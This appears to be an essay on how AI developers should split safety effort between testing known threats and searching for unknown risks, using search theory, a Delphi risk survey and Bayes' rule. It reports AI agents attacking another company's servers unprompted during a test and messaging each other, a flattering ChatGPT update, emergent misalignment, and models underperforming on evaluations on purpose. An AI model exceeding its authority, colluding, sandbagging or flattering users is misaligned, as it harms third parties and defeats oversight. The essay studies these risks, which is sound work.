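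ExploitGym covered the right threat, but its scores could not reveal that an agent had attacked another company's servers. They record only whether an agent captured the answer on its assigned target, so such an attack looks the same in the results as a simple failure. Testing the models under normal conditions might not have helped either. In an evaluation it built afterwards, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

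### A warning that came in time

Three months before the break-in, a confirmatory test had shown that AI models could carry out long cyberattacks by themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, building harder tests as the models improve. One of these tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

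Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had solved before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

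Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and the rise from 3 to 6 could be due to chance. But one complete run is enough to show that a model can do it, which was the main thing AISI wanted to know.

AISI's result also gave outsiders evidence from a source other than the developer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced the model, and that sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. AISI had no product to promote, and it could compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models on the same 32 steps. It advised organisations to install security updates promptly and tighten access controls, and it began planning tests against networks with active defences.

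Open-ended exploration would have been a poor way to get this evidence. A tester with no particular threat in mind is unlikely to build a corporate network and run the same attack on it ten times with each model. AISI could do this because people had described the threat in enough detail to turn it into steps.

AISI made clear that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack, whereas nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July. AISI's results gave readers in April good reason to expect models capable of such an attack, but no evidence about whether a model would mount one without being told to, or recruit hundreds of others to help.

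### Where more searching would have helped

The cases show three ways to miss a risk, and hiring more people to search would fix only some of them. One is that no one is looking, as with emergent misalignment. A team studying self-knowledge found it because a model gave itself a low score and the researchers were curious. If more people had been asking fine-tuned models idle questions, someone would have been more likely to discover it earlier.

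In April 2025, OpenAI testers noticed that something was wrong, and the company overruled them. Another tester with the same vague unease would probably have made little difference, because OpenAI had not decided what it would halt in response to such a warning or how much proof it would require.

In the Hugging Face case, the test covered the right threat but the wrong path. A team searching for new paths within cybersecurity might have led OpenAI to take the May messages more seriously, although it would still have needed the authority to halt a run. It would not have needed many new experiments, because its first job would have been to read the reasoning that the agents were already writing down, and the messages they were posting to one another, during tests OpenAI had paid for.

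## The case for concentrating on known severe threats

Someone who wants most safety effort to go to well-described threats, like the network attack that AISI simulated, can argue from five premises:

1. A few threats account for most of the expected harm from advanced AI, where expected harm means the size of each harm multiplied by its probability.
2. People understand these threats well enough to write tests for them.
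3. Running the same tests repeatedly lets developers set thresholds, and lets outsiders check that developers act when a model crosses one.
4. The specialists who can do this work are scarce.
5. Open-ended searching rarely finds anything as severe as the threats already listed.

Most effort should therefore go to testing for listed threats. This conclusion leaves room for a few people to search for new risks, so showing that some searching is worthwhile doesn't refute it.

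### Two institutes that narrowed their scope

Two governments have acted on a similar argument. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* attributes the change to the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though Kyle said its work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said it had focused on security from the start, so the announcement may partly have described work already under way.

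Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, warned that the narrower approach could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Bias is a thoroughly described risk with many benchmarks, so Birtwistle was objecting to the agency covering fewer known risks, not to a failure to search for new ones.

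The US centre made a similar choice. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Department of Commerce announced that the centre's evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre has since been renamed, but the same wording appears in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

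The words "such as" leave the American list open, but "demonstrable" narrows it, because nobody can demonstrate a risk before finding it. Neither government's announcement came with an estimate of how much of the total harm its chosen threats account for, so evidence for the first premise has to come from elsewhere.

### How concentrated the harm is

The largest recent attempt to rank AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which panelists answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons before revising their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

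The panel considered 24 categories of risk. Peter Slattery, a member of the study's core team, and his colleagues had earlier distilled these from 1,725 documented risks. For each category, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity if companies and governments carry on as they are.

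| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The "dangerous capabilities" category covers a model's abilities to do things such as design weapons, deceive people and copy itself, whether a person misuses them or the model acts by itself. This category and the one for weapons and cyberattacks are the closest to what the two institutes test. They also have the highest probabilities of catastrophe, which partly supports the institutes' choice.

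These two categories are not far ahead of the others, though. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and all 24 more than 5%. The 24 probabilities add up to at least 250 percentage points, of which these two categories contribute 42.5, or at most 17%. The total isn't a probability, and the categories overlap, but it roughly shows how widely the panel spread its concern.

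A defender of the first premise can reply that the severity scale hides how concentrated the expected harm is. Its top level covers everything from a million deaths to human extinction, so experts could not record that one catastrophe might be a thousand times worse than another. A 20% chance of a million deaths comes to 200,000 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of a billion deaths comes to 10 million, fifty times as many. If engineered pandemics can kill a billion people and most other AI risks can't, a few threats could account for most of the expected harm even though the panel gave many risks similar probabilities. The study's ratings are too coarse to show whether this is the case.

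The panel also disagreed about what to worry about most. All 272 experts could pick up to three of the 24 risks as their top concerns. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The leading concern received about twice that share, but nearly three quarters of the experts did not pick it. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a top concern but twentieth for severity.

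Experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe is. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks with no historical record, including misalignment and dangerous capabilities, than about risks such as cybercrime.

The panel's probabilities may well be too high. Many of its members work on AI risk, some volunteered, and each rated the subjects closest to their own work. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for far worse outcomes, such as 800 million deaths. If the panel exaggerated every risk equally, its ranking would not change, but specialists in one field may exaggerate more than those in another.

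Two other features of the study matter more for dividing effort. First, competitive dynamics (companies or states racing to deploy AI) and power centralization are both in the top five, and no test of a single model can measure either. Even someone who accepts this ranking would have to look beyond model testing to cover the worst risks. Second, all 24 categories came from documented risks, so the panel had no chance to estimate how much harm undocumented risks might cause, and the first premise depends on that estimate.

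### What a test can settle

Whether the second premise holds depends largely on what people want the tests to establish. If a model finds a software flaw in front of an evaluator, the test has shown that it can find software flaws. Showing that nobody could misuse the model is much harder. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluators would have to find and deal with "all threat vectors that malicious actors could exploit", meaning all the routes by which someone could do harm. If an attacker thinks of a route that the evaluators missed, the evaluators' reassuring result was wrong.

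Barnett and Thiergart give an example of how wrong such a result can be, even on a narrow and well-described task. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one common kind of flaw. A later project, Naptime, put the same model inside better supporting software without retraining it, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. If the threshold had been 50%, the model would have passed on the first result and failed on the second.

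Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could, in principle, stay ahead of amateurs, because developers can give evaluators a version of the model without safety training or let them train it further to bring out dangerous abilities. Evaluators lose this advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them. Staying ahead of a hostile state is harder, partly because information about what the state can do is classified. A model acting on its own is also difficult to stay ahead of, since it might use abilities that no evaluator managed to draw out, or do badly on the test on purpose.

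The second premise therefore holds for detecting danger in a listed area, but only partly for ruling it out. To rule out biological misuse with any confidence, someone has to keep looking for routes to it that the threat model leaves out, which is a form of discovery. The premise is a good reason to have virologists work on biology, but a weaker reason to have them rerun the same 200 questions on every model.

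### Thresholds and accountability

Repeated tests do produce the benefit claimed in the third premise. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, many of them on models whose safeguards the developers had reduced or removed. The centre also had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. An evaluator with that much experience is well placed to tell whether a new model is unusual. Barnett and Thiergart, who are critical of evaluations in general, accept that the results can give governments and developers a shared reference point for deciding when to act.

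This benefit remains even when a test misses some routes, because a positive result is enough to cross the threshold and trigger action. If a model scores 170 on the virology test, the company has to respond regardless of what the test left out, but a score of 95 doesn't give it an equally strong reason to relax.

Teams searching for new risks can't offer thresholds of this kind, but they can still be accountable for their effort. SaferAI's criterion requires promises of time, money and access, which an auditor could check without knowing in advance what the teams ought to find.

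### Scarce specialists and rare finds

Few people know enough virology to write a good question set, and fewer still could also work in the classified settings that the American testing agreements allow for. But the fourth premise wrongly treats specialists in different risks as one pool. In the Delphi panel, 84 people claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 111 in overreliance on AI and 34 in environmental harm. These numbers show that experts on AI risk aren't interchangeable, though they can't show how many of each kind exist, because the panel wasn't a census of the field.

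The nurse and the fraud investigator on the exploring team couldn't write virology questions, so sending them home would save some money but wouldn't make any more virologists available. The scarcity of virologists is a strong reason not to use them for general exploration, but a much weaker reason to stop other people from doing it. The two teams do compete for computing power, access to the model before release, and the attention of managers who have to read both sets of findings.

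The fifth premise, about rare finds, has the least evidence, though recent cases appear to support it. The flattering ChatGPT update and the models trained on insecure code were troubling, but neither came near OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths for tracking a risk. The Hugging Face attack was more alarming, but it fell within a listed domain and began during a test of that domain. The most severe listed threats, such as biological weapons and attacks on computer networks, were also familiar long before chatbots existed.

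But this comparison is unfair to searching. People judge AI-assisted bioterrorism by the last step of its threat model, an attack that nobody has observed, but they judge the flattering update by what happened in the few days before OpenAI withdrew it. A threat model for emergent misalignment might end with a misaligned model running part of a power grid, which would look much more like the entries on the list. There have also been few systematic searches, so the record of severe finds would probably be short even if there were many to find.

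### Mines that nobody can detect yet

A broader objection is that testing listed threats, even when done well, is only one of a developer's tasks. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer compare developing frontier AI to walking into a minefield. Walkers must avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones they can't yet detect. For developers, this means managing the threats people understand, learning more about the risks, and allowing for threats that nobody yet understands.

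Collman and colleagues reviewed five frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the latest from March 2025. Most included some attempt to manage known threats. Some included small steps to improve detection, and the reviewers credit Anthropic and Google DeepMind for publishing research on models' misbehaviour. The frameworks largely lacked allowances for undetected threats.

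Collman and colleagues' clearest example is persuasion. Anthropic wrote that it didn't yet understand highly persuasive models well enough to include them in its commitments. Elsewhere in the same framework, it committed to making a compelling case that none of the threats it wasn't evaluating posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that a company that leaves out a risk because it doesn't understand it can't also be confident that the risk is small.

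The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, but it represents only the views of its three authors. Barnett and Thiergart also wrote their paper at MIRI, so the two critiques are less independent than they look. Some of the frameworks are also out of date. But SaferAI separately examined a larger set of frameworks and reached a similar conclusion about unknown risks, so the claim that frameworks neglect detection doesn't depend on sharing MIRI's pessimism.

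It is less clear that the objection supports a bigger search budget. Searching helps with the second task, improving detection, but it can't do the third, which is to handle the risks that remain undetected however hard people look. Collman and colleagues want developers to allow for those risks with a margin of safety, by estimating the total risk, including the chance that they have missed something, and stopping if it is too high. A company could accept all of this, slow down, and still spend most of its testing budget on biology and cybersecurity.

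### Safeguards that don't depend on the list

Defenders of the list can answer the concern about undetected threats by arguing that a developer needn't identify every danger if its safeguards work against dangers in general. Saeri and colleagues similarly note that safeguards on the model itself can, in principle, reduce many risks at once. Their examples include alignment techniques, security for model weights, filters on user prompts and classifiers that check the model's answers.

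These safeguards differ in how general they are. Securing the weights is the most general, because a thief who can't get the model can't misuse it for anything, listed or unlisted. The ability to withdraw a model is similarly general, and OpenAI used it in April 2025 against a problem it had no test for. A filter is less general, because somebody has to decide what it should block. One built to catch weapon recipes will let through a conversation in which the model encourages a user to stop taking his medicine.

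Monitoring and staged release fall in between. Automated monitors help only if someone runs them, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face attack. Staged release means giving a model to a few people first, which limits the damage from an unknown problem during that stage. It protects everyone else only if somebody notices the problem before the next stage. OpenAI tried the flattering update on a small group, but the ratings and usage figures it collected didn't reveal the problem.

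The frameworks' if-then form creates another gap because it ties stronger safeguards to listed dangers. Collman and colleagues point out that abilities tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may have crossed unlisted ones too. They warn that a safeguard aimed at one ability may not cover the others. But this pattern also gives some support to using a list. If abilities do improve together, a virology threshold can help protect against unrelated dangers, provided that crossing it triggers a general safeguard, such as better security.

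The tripwire misses harms that don't depend on greater ability. The flattering update was no better at designing weapons than the version it replaced, and its tendency to please users would not have crossed any threshold in biology or cybersecurity. Safeguards on a model also cannot address some risks at all. Saeri and colleagues include the concentration of power among these because it comes from markets and politics.

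General safeguards can replace some of the search for new risks, mainly where the danger comes from a highly capable model getting into the wrong hands. They are a poor replacement where the model does harm through ordinary use, because someone still has to recognise the harm.

### When the list should come first

Defenders of the list can also argue that a broad search for new risks takes time from urgent work. This argument is stronger the closer a model is to a threshold. Suppose next year's model gets 138 of the virology questions right, two short of the company's threshold. In another week, a virologist might find that a better prompt raises the score to 150, and the company would then have to strengthen its safeguards before release. Spending that week on general exploration would be reckless. If the model gets only 30 right, another week on the same questions will probably change nothing,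 and the case for putting the list first is much weaker.

Testing also deserves priority when it includes a search for new routes to the listed harm, and when a bad result would trigger safeguards that also protect against other harms. Under those conditions, the premises about testing and thresholds hold, and the premise about scarcity holds for the specialists the tests need.

It is harder to rely on the claims that a few threats account for most of the harm and that searching rarely finds anything as bad. Both claims depend partly on risks outside the list of known threats, so more testing of those threats can't show whether the claims are true. A developer that wants to justify putting most of its effort into known threats needs at least enough people searching for new risks to find out.

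## How a safety budget should be split in theory

The right number of searchers depends on how much harm one more week of their work would avert, compared with one more week of testing. If a developer expects the extra week of testing to avert more, it should move weeks from searching to testing until the last week spent on each averts the same expected harm. Economists call this equalising marginal returns.

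The rule compares the value of each team's final week of work. A testing team may have averted far more harm over the year than a searching team and still be adding almost nothing by December. The rule can also assign all the time to testing, if even the first week of searching is worth less than the final week of testing.

### From submarines to budgets

The mathematics behind this rule comes from hunting submarines. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) traces it to Bernard Koopman and his colleagues, who worked for the US Navy during the Second World War. Koopman set out the theory in a 1946 report, which was still confidential when he published a reworked version in a journal (Koopman, 1957). Richardson recommends a 1975 book by Stone for a modern, rigorous account. Search teams have since used the theory to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and for the sunken submarine Scorpion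 in 1968.

Koopman needed to know how the chance of finding a submarine grows with search effort, and Engler (1970) gives the derivation in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*. An aircraft searches an area A by sweeping a strip of width W along a track of length L. Koopman conservatively assumed a random track, so the aircraft sometimes crosses water it has already searched. If the track is divided into N short pieces, each has a chance of WL/(NA) of passing over the submarine, so the chance that all miss is (1 − WL/(NA))^N. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches e^(−WL/A), so the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−WL/A).

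The search has diminishing returns. A track that would cover the area once if it never overlapped itself gives a 63% chance of finding the submarine. Doubling its length raises the chance only to 86%, because the aircraft spends more and more of its time over water it has already searched.

Koopman then supposed that the submarine was in one of two regions. The aircraft should start in the region with the higher probability per square mile and search there until that probability has fallen to the other region's level, then divide its time between the two. If it doesn't have enough fuel to reach that point, it should not search the other region at all.

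This becomes a theory of safety budgets if two kinds of work replace the two regions, and the expected harm averted replaces the chance of finding a submarine. Iida (1984) had already gone partway by giving each hiding place its own reward and deducting a penalty for search time. A submarine can be in only one region, whereas listed and unlisted risks can both be real. The method still works because the planner maximises a sum of two curves in both cases.

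### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A developer has 100 weeks of specialist time. Spending x weeks on testing averts 100(1 − e^(−0.05x)) units of harm, and spending y weeks on searching averts 40(1 − e^(−0.02y)). Testing can therefore avert at most 100 units, and searching at most 40. Each week of testing averts about 5% of the harm that testing could still avert, while the figure for searching is about 2%.

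The first week of testing averts 4.9 units and the first week of searching averts 0.8, so testing is about six times as valuable at first. A manager who compared only these first weeks would put everyone on testing and avert 99 units.

But after 55 weeks, testing has already averted 94 of the 100 units it could avert, and another week would add only about a third of a unit. If the developer spends the other 45 weeks on searching, it averts another 24 units, for a total of 117. The last of those 45 weeks also adds about a third of a unit, so moving a week in either direction would gain nothing. This split is the point where the slopes of the two curves are equal, 5e^(−0.05x) = 0.8e^(−0.02y), with x + y = 100.

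The best split changes with the size of the budget.

| Weeks available | Weeks of testing | Weeks of searching | Harm averted | Harm averted by testing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 63 | 63 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 94 | 92 |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 117 | 99 |
| 200 | 83 | 117 | 135 | 100 |

The first weeks of effort, about 37 of them, should all go to testing. After that, another week of testing would avert less than the 0.8 units that a first week of searching would avert. About five of every seven further weeks should then go to searching, because its returns fall more slowly than those of testing.

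The developer doesn't need to know its whole budget in advance. Richardson reports Stone's result that, when the target stays still and returns diminish steadily, a searcher who makes the best use of each additional bit of effort also ends up with the best overall plan. The manager can therefore start everyone on testing and move people to searching as testing becomes less productive. This approach would fail if searching were slow to produce results. If a new team needed two months to learn how a model behaves before it found anything, its first week would look worthless, and the manager would have to judge several months of searching as a whole.

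### Small evaluators and large developers

On these numbers, an evaluator with 20 weeks should spend them all on testing. If it moved five weeks to searching, it would lose about 10 units and gain about 4. A developer with 200 weeks should spend some of them searching, because if it only tests, its second hundred weeks avert less than one unit in total.

The 37 weeks should include everyone's testing of the same model, though, not just one organisation's. Suppose the developer has already done 60 weeks of testing and shares the results with the small evaluator. Another week of testing would then avert only a quarter of a unit, while each of the evaluator's 20 weeks would avert more than half a unit if spent searching. The evaluator should now spend all 20 weeks searching, even though its budget hasn't changed.

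This assumes that outsiders believe the developer's results. AISI's cyberattack simulation, for example, would have persuaded fewer people if Anthropic had run it. An evaluator may therefore have good reason to repeat some of a developer's tests, but it has much less reason to spend its whole budget on them.

### When the inputs are guesses

Nobody has measured either curve for a real AI model. The most doubtful number in the example is the 40 units that searching could avert, because it describes harms nobody has identified. A search that finds nothing should lower that number, by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to find something.

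The best split changes less than the guess about how much searching could avert. If searching could avert only 10 units in all, a quarter of the original figure, the best split would still give it about 25 weeks. The benefit would be small, with the developer averting about 102 units instead of 99.

Guessing wrong within this range also does fairly little harm. A developer that plans for 40 units when the truth is 10 ends up about 2 units below the best it could have done. If it plans for 10 and the truth is 40, it loses about 4. The worst mistake is to search for 45 weeks when there is nothing to find, which loses nearly 6. The case for a well-funded developer doing some searching is therefore stronger than the case for any exact share.

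The example also treats the two kinds of work as separate, but a discovery usually prevents little harm until someone follows it up. After Betley's team found emergent misalignment, other researchers had to measure how common it was and which models showed it. If every three weeks of searching create one week of follow-up testing, and discoveries prevent no harm without that testing, the best split of 100 weeks is about 56 weeks on the original list, 33 on searching and 11 on follow-up. Most of the follow-up time comes out of searching, and the original list keeps almost the same share as before.

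Searching is more valuable over several years because a risk discovered this year can go on next year's list of known threats, and testers can then check every new model for it. A manager who credits the searching team only with harm averted this year will give it too little time.

### The rising cost of new discoveries

The exponential curve is another assumption. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) accepted it for many military searches but saw drawbacks elsewhere, and worked out a rule that doesn't depend on it. Engler gives mineral and oil prospecting as examples where the curve fails. It may also fail for the search for new AI risks, and software security offers some evidence on how the returns to that search might fall.

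Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how to find software flaws with fuzzers, tools that look for inputs that make a program crash. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total.

By their calculation, 512 machines would take less than a minute to find the same flaws that one machine had found in 5 hours 40 minutes. But finding additional flaws within a fixed time required exponentially more machines, perhaps twice as many for each new flaw as for the one before.

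Böhme and Falk attribute the difference to some flaws being much easier to find than others. A few are so common that almost any search will find them, while a great many are extremely rare. Once the common ones are gone, each remaining flaw takes far longer to find than the last. The pattern disappears if only one flaw is left or if all are equally easy to find.

The researchers simulated the extra machines by dividing the times recorded in real searches by the number of machines. This ignores the work of coordinating the machines, so the real cost of finding a new flaw would be higher.

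If the search for AI risks followed this pattern, the worked example would give searching too much time. Suppose searching still starts at about 0.8 units a week, but the first 5.5 units take 10 weeks, the next 5.5 take 20 and the next 5.5 take 40. With 100 weeks to divide, the best share for searching falls from 45 weeks to about 34. Searching still becomes worthwhile after 37 weeks of testing, because the first week of searching is worth about the same as before. A steep slowdown in searching therefore reduces the time it should get but doesn't eliminate it.

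Fuzzing is an imperfect guide to AI risks. A fuzzer picks its inputs largely at random, while a nurse testing a model can use one worrying answer about medicines to think of a better question. The number of flaws is also a poor measure of harm, because a flaw that takes years to find may be the worst. When a program has never been fuzzed, most of its flaws turn up with relatively little effort. A developer that has hardly searched for unlisted risks may likewise still be able to find new ones easily.

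Practitioners who discussed the fuzzing results with Böhme and Falk thought that better tools would help more than extra machines, and one suggested that such tools could cut the cost by orders of magnitude. In search theory, *Search with Improvements of Detection Rates* (1987) describes a similar choice, in which a person looking for a lost ball in a field can spend time either looking or making the ball easier to find. In the worked example, suppose the developer spends 10 of its 45 searching weeks building a tool that helps staff read transcripts. If the tool doubles the speed of the search, the remaining 35 weeks avert 30 units, compared with 24 for 45 weeks without it.

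Both curves also partly start again when a developer releases a new model, because some of what its testers and searchers learned about the old one no longer applies. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* similarly claims that each more capable AI model brings previously undiscoverable security flaws within reach, though AISLE is a security company with a commercial interest in that claim.

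### Very large harms

Averages cause a different problem when a few events do most of the damage. Suppose the 40 units that searching could avert each year come from a 1% annual chance of a 4,000-unit catastrophe. In about nine decades out of ten, no such catastrophe would happen even if nobody searched, and the searching team would look like a waste of money in the developer's records.

The best split also depends on how bad events that have never happened would be, so a wrong guess could overturn the whole plan. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 40,000 units instead of 4,000, searching could avert 400 units a year, and its first week would be worth more than the first week of testing. The best split would then be about 22 weeks of testing and 78 of searching. The same reasoning can favour testing, since a listed threat such as an engineered pandemic may also be far worse than anyone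 has assumed.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate such costs. It sorts catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. One team writes detailed scenarios, which moves catastrophes from the unimagined category to the imagined one. Insurance underwriters then estimate how often each scenario would occur and how much it would cost. The organisers add the results to estimates based on real events, publish them and commission another scenario.

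The idea comes from terrorism insurance. In a regular survey for the US terrorism insurance programme, insurers estimated their losses from a car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. No such attack has happened, but insurers know which buildings and workers they cover there. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and spreads it through New York subway cars carrying 5,000 people.

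The expected yearly loss from a scenario is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. If underwriters expect an event once in 200 years, at a cost of $50 billion, the expected loss is $250 million a year. Suppose an analyst who relies on the historical record has a 20% probability of thinking of the scenario by chance. On average, the analyst's estimate will be $200 million a year lower than the underwriters'. Carpenter and colleagues call this gap a bias, but they measure it against the underwriters' estimate. If the underwriters are wrong, the analyst could be closer to the truth.

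Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to guard against exaggeration. A writer has reason to make a scenario vivid, but a sceptical underwriter can still give it a very low frequency. The safeguard fails if the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that this could happen.

They also recommend running another round only as long as the scenario and the underwriting cost no more than the round adds in better estimates, ideas for prevention and future options. This applies the marginal rule to scenarios instead of weeks. They expect the early rounds to have the greatest advantage over casual speculation. Returns may fall if underwriters learn most of what they need to know about one bioweapon scenario from the one before, or hold up if AI keeps creating new kinds of risk.

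The terrorism survey is a better precedent for estimating costs than for estimating frequencies, because its questions to insurers are mainly about their losses. Underwriters have little evidence for judging how often an AI system will do something no AI system has done. The examples in *Dark Speculation* are also close to known threats. Developers already list chemical and biological weapons as threats, so the subway scenario only adds detail to a known one.

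Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Writers may keep producing stories similar to what they already know, and even a varied group will fail to imagine some events. The model doesn't explain how large that remainder is, although how much a developer should search depends partly on it. The basic version also treats catastrophes as independent, although damage to a power grid could spread to transport and finance. A misaligned AI system might deliberately choose actions missing from the published scenarios, which would be a reason to keep some scenarios private.

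The calculation and the worked example also assume risk neutrality, so they treat a certain loss of $1 billion the same as a 1% chance of losing $100 billion. A government might reasonably pay more to avoid the chance of the larger loss.

Scenario writing can still improve the guesses that go into a budget, particularly about how bad an imagined harm would be. It is less likely to uncover surprising model behaviour. The researchers surveyed by Betley's team had not expected that training a model on insecure code would make it praise the enslavement of humans, and a panel of underwriters would have had no such scenario to price.

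## What a search that finds nothing shows

The virology team can compare its model's score with a threshold, but the exploring team has no similar standard for judging its result if it finds nothing in two weeks. The model may have no problem that the six testers could have noticed, or it may have one that they missed.

A search that finds no problems produces a null result, which is still evidence about the model. The strength of the evidence depends on search power, the probability that the search would have found a given kind of problem if the model had one.

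### Bayes' rule for a failed search

If 30 of 100 models have a hidden problem, a search with a power of 50% finds it in 15 of them. The search finds nothing in the other 85, but 15 of those also have the problem, so a model in which the search finds nothing still has about an 18% chance of having it. A search with a power of only 10% finds the problem in 3 models and misses it in 27 of the remaining 97, so finding nothing lowers the chance only from 30% to 28%.

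Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, covers the general case. Let p be the probability that the problem exists before anyone searches, known as the prior, and let d be the search power. The search finds nothing with probability 1 − pd. The problem exists and the search misses it with probability p(1 − d). After a null result, the probability that the problem exists is therefore

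p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

This assumes that the searchers never report a problem in a model that doesn't have one.

The formula is simpler in odds, because a null result multiplies the odds of a problem by 1 − d. If the search has a power of 50%, a null result halves the odds. This helps when people disagree about the prior, because they can all use the same value of d. An optimist who starts at 5% should go down to about 3%, and a pessimist who starts at 60% should go down to about 43%. A search team therefore helps readers more by publishing the search's power than by declaring the model safe.

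The power of a search also affects how much of next year's budget should go to searching. Suppose the 40 units of harm that searching could avert in the worked example all come from one possible problem with a 30% chance of existing. If a search with 50% power finds nothing, the 40 units fall to about 24, and the best share for searching falls from 45 weeks in 100 to 38. If a search with 10% power finds nothing, 37 units remain and the best share is 44 weeks. A manager who disbands the exploring team after one fortnight that finds nothing is assuming that the search had high power.

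A search's power depends on the kind of problem it is looking for. The six testers would almost certainly notice a model that insulted them, but would almost certainly miss one that misbehaved only after a secret trigger, like the version Betley's team trained. So d must always be defined for a particular kind of problem, which is difficult when the search is meant to find kinds that nobody has described. Each of the methods below only partly solves this.

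### The rule of three

Suppose a tester holds 300 independent conversations with a model and none of them contains dangerous medical advice. If the model gave such advice at a rate r, the chance of 300 clean conversations would be (1 − r)^300. That chance is 5% when r is about 1%, so the tester can rule out any higher rate with 95% confidence. For any large number of conversations n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

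A bound of 1% is weak for a popular model. A rate just below 1% would mean almost 10 million cases of dangerous advice in a billion conversations. To lower the bound to one case in a billion, the tester would need three billion conversations with no dangerous advice.

The trials also have to be independent, and in practice they often resemble one another. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated audit with the settings that Anthropic uses before a release. It generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. If a behaviour appeared in none of the transcripts, and each was an independent trial, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.14%. But if transcripts from the same instruction always turned out alike, the audit would amount to only 700 trials, and the bound would be 0.43%.

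The 3/n bound applies only to conversations chosen the way the tester chose them. If every conversation was short, 300 clean ones are no evidence about how the model behaves after several hours. Auditors who deliberately try to provoke failures will usually find higher rates than occur in ordinary use. Anthropic advises caution about the frequencies from such searches because its auditors aim at failures and tailor scenarios to particular models. When a search of this kind finds nothing, the result can be more reassuring than 3/n suggests, provided the auditors were looking for the right kinds of failure.

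### The Good-Turing estimate

The rule of three applies only when a team is counting a specific, named behaviour. An exploring team doesn't have one, but it can use what it has seen to estimate how much it hasn't seen.

Suppose the team logs 400 odd responses and sorts them into 60 types, 20 of which turned up only once. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of types seen once divided by the number of observations. Here it is 20/400, so the next odd response has about a 5% chance of being a new type. This works because, if the team picked one of the 400 responses at random, its type would be missing from the other 399 only if that response was the sole example, which is true of 20 responses in 400.

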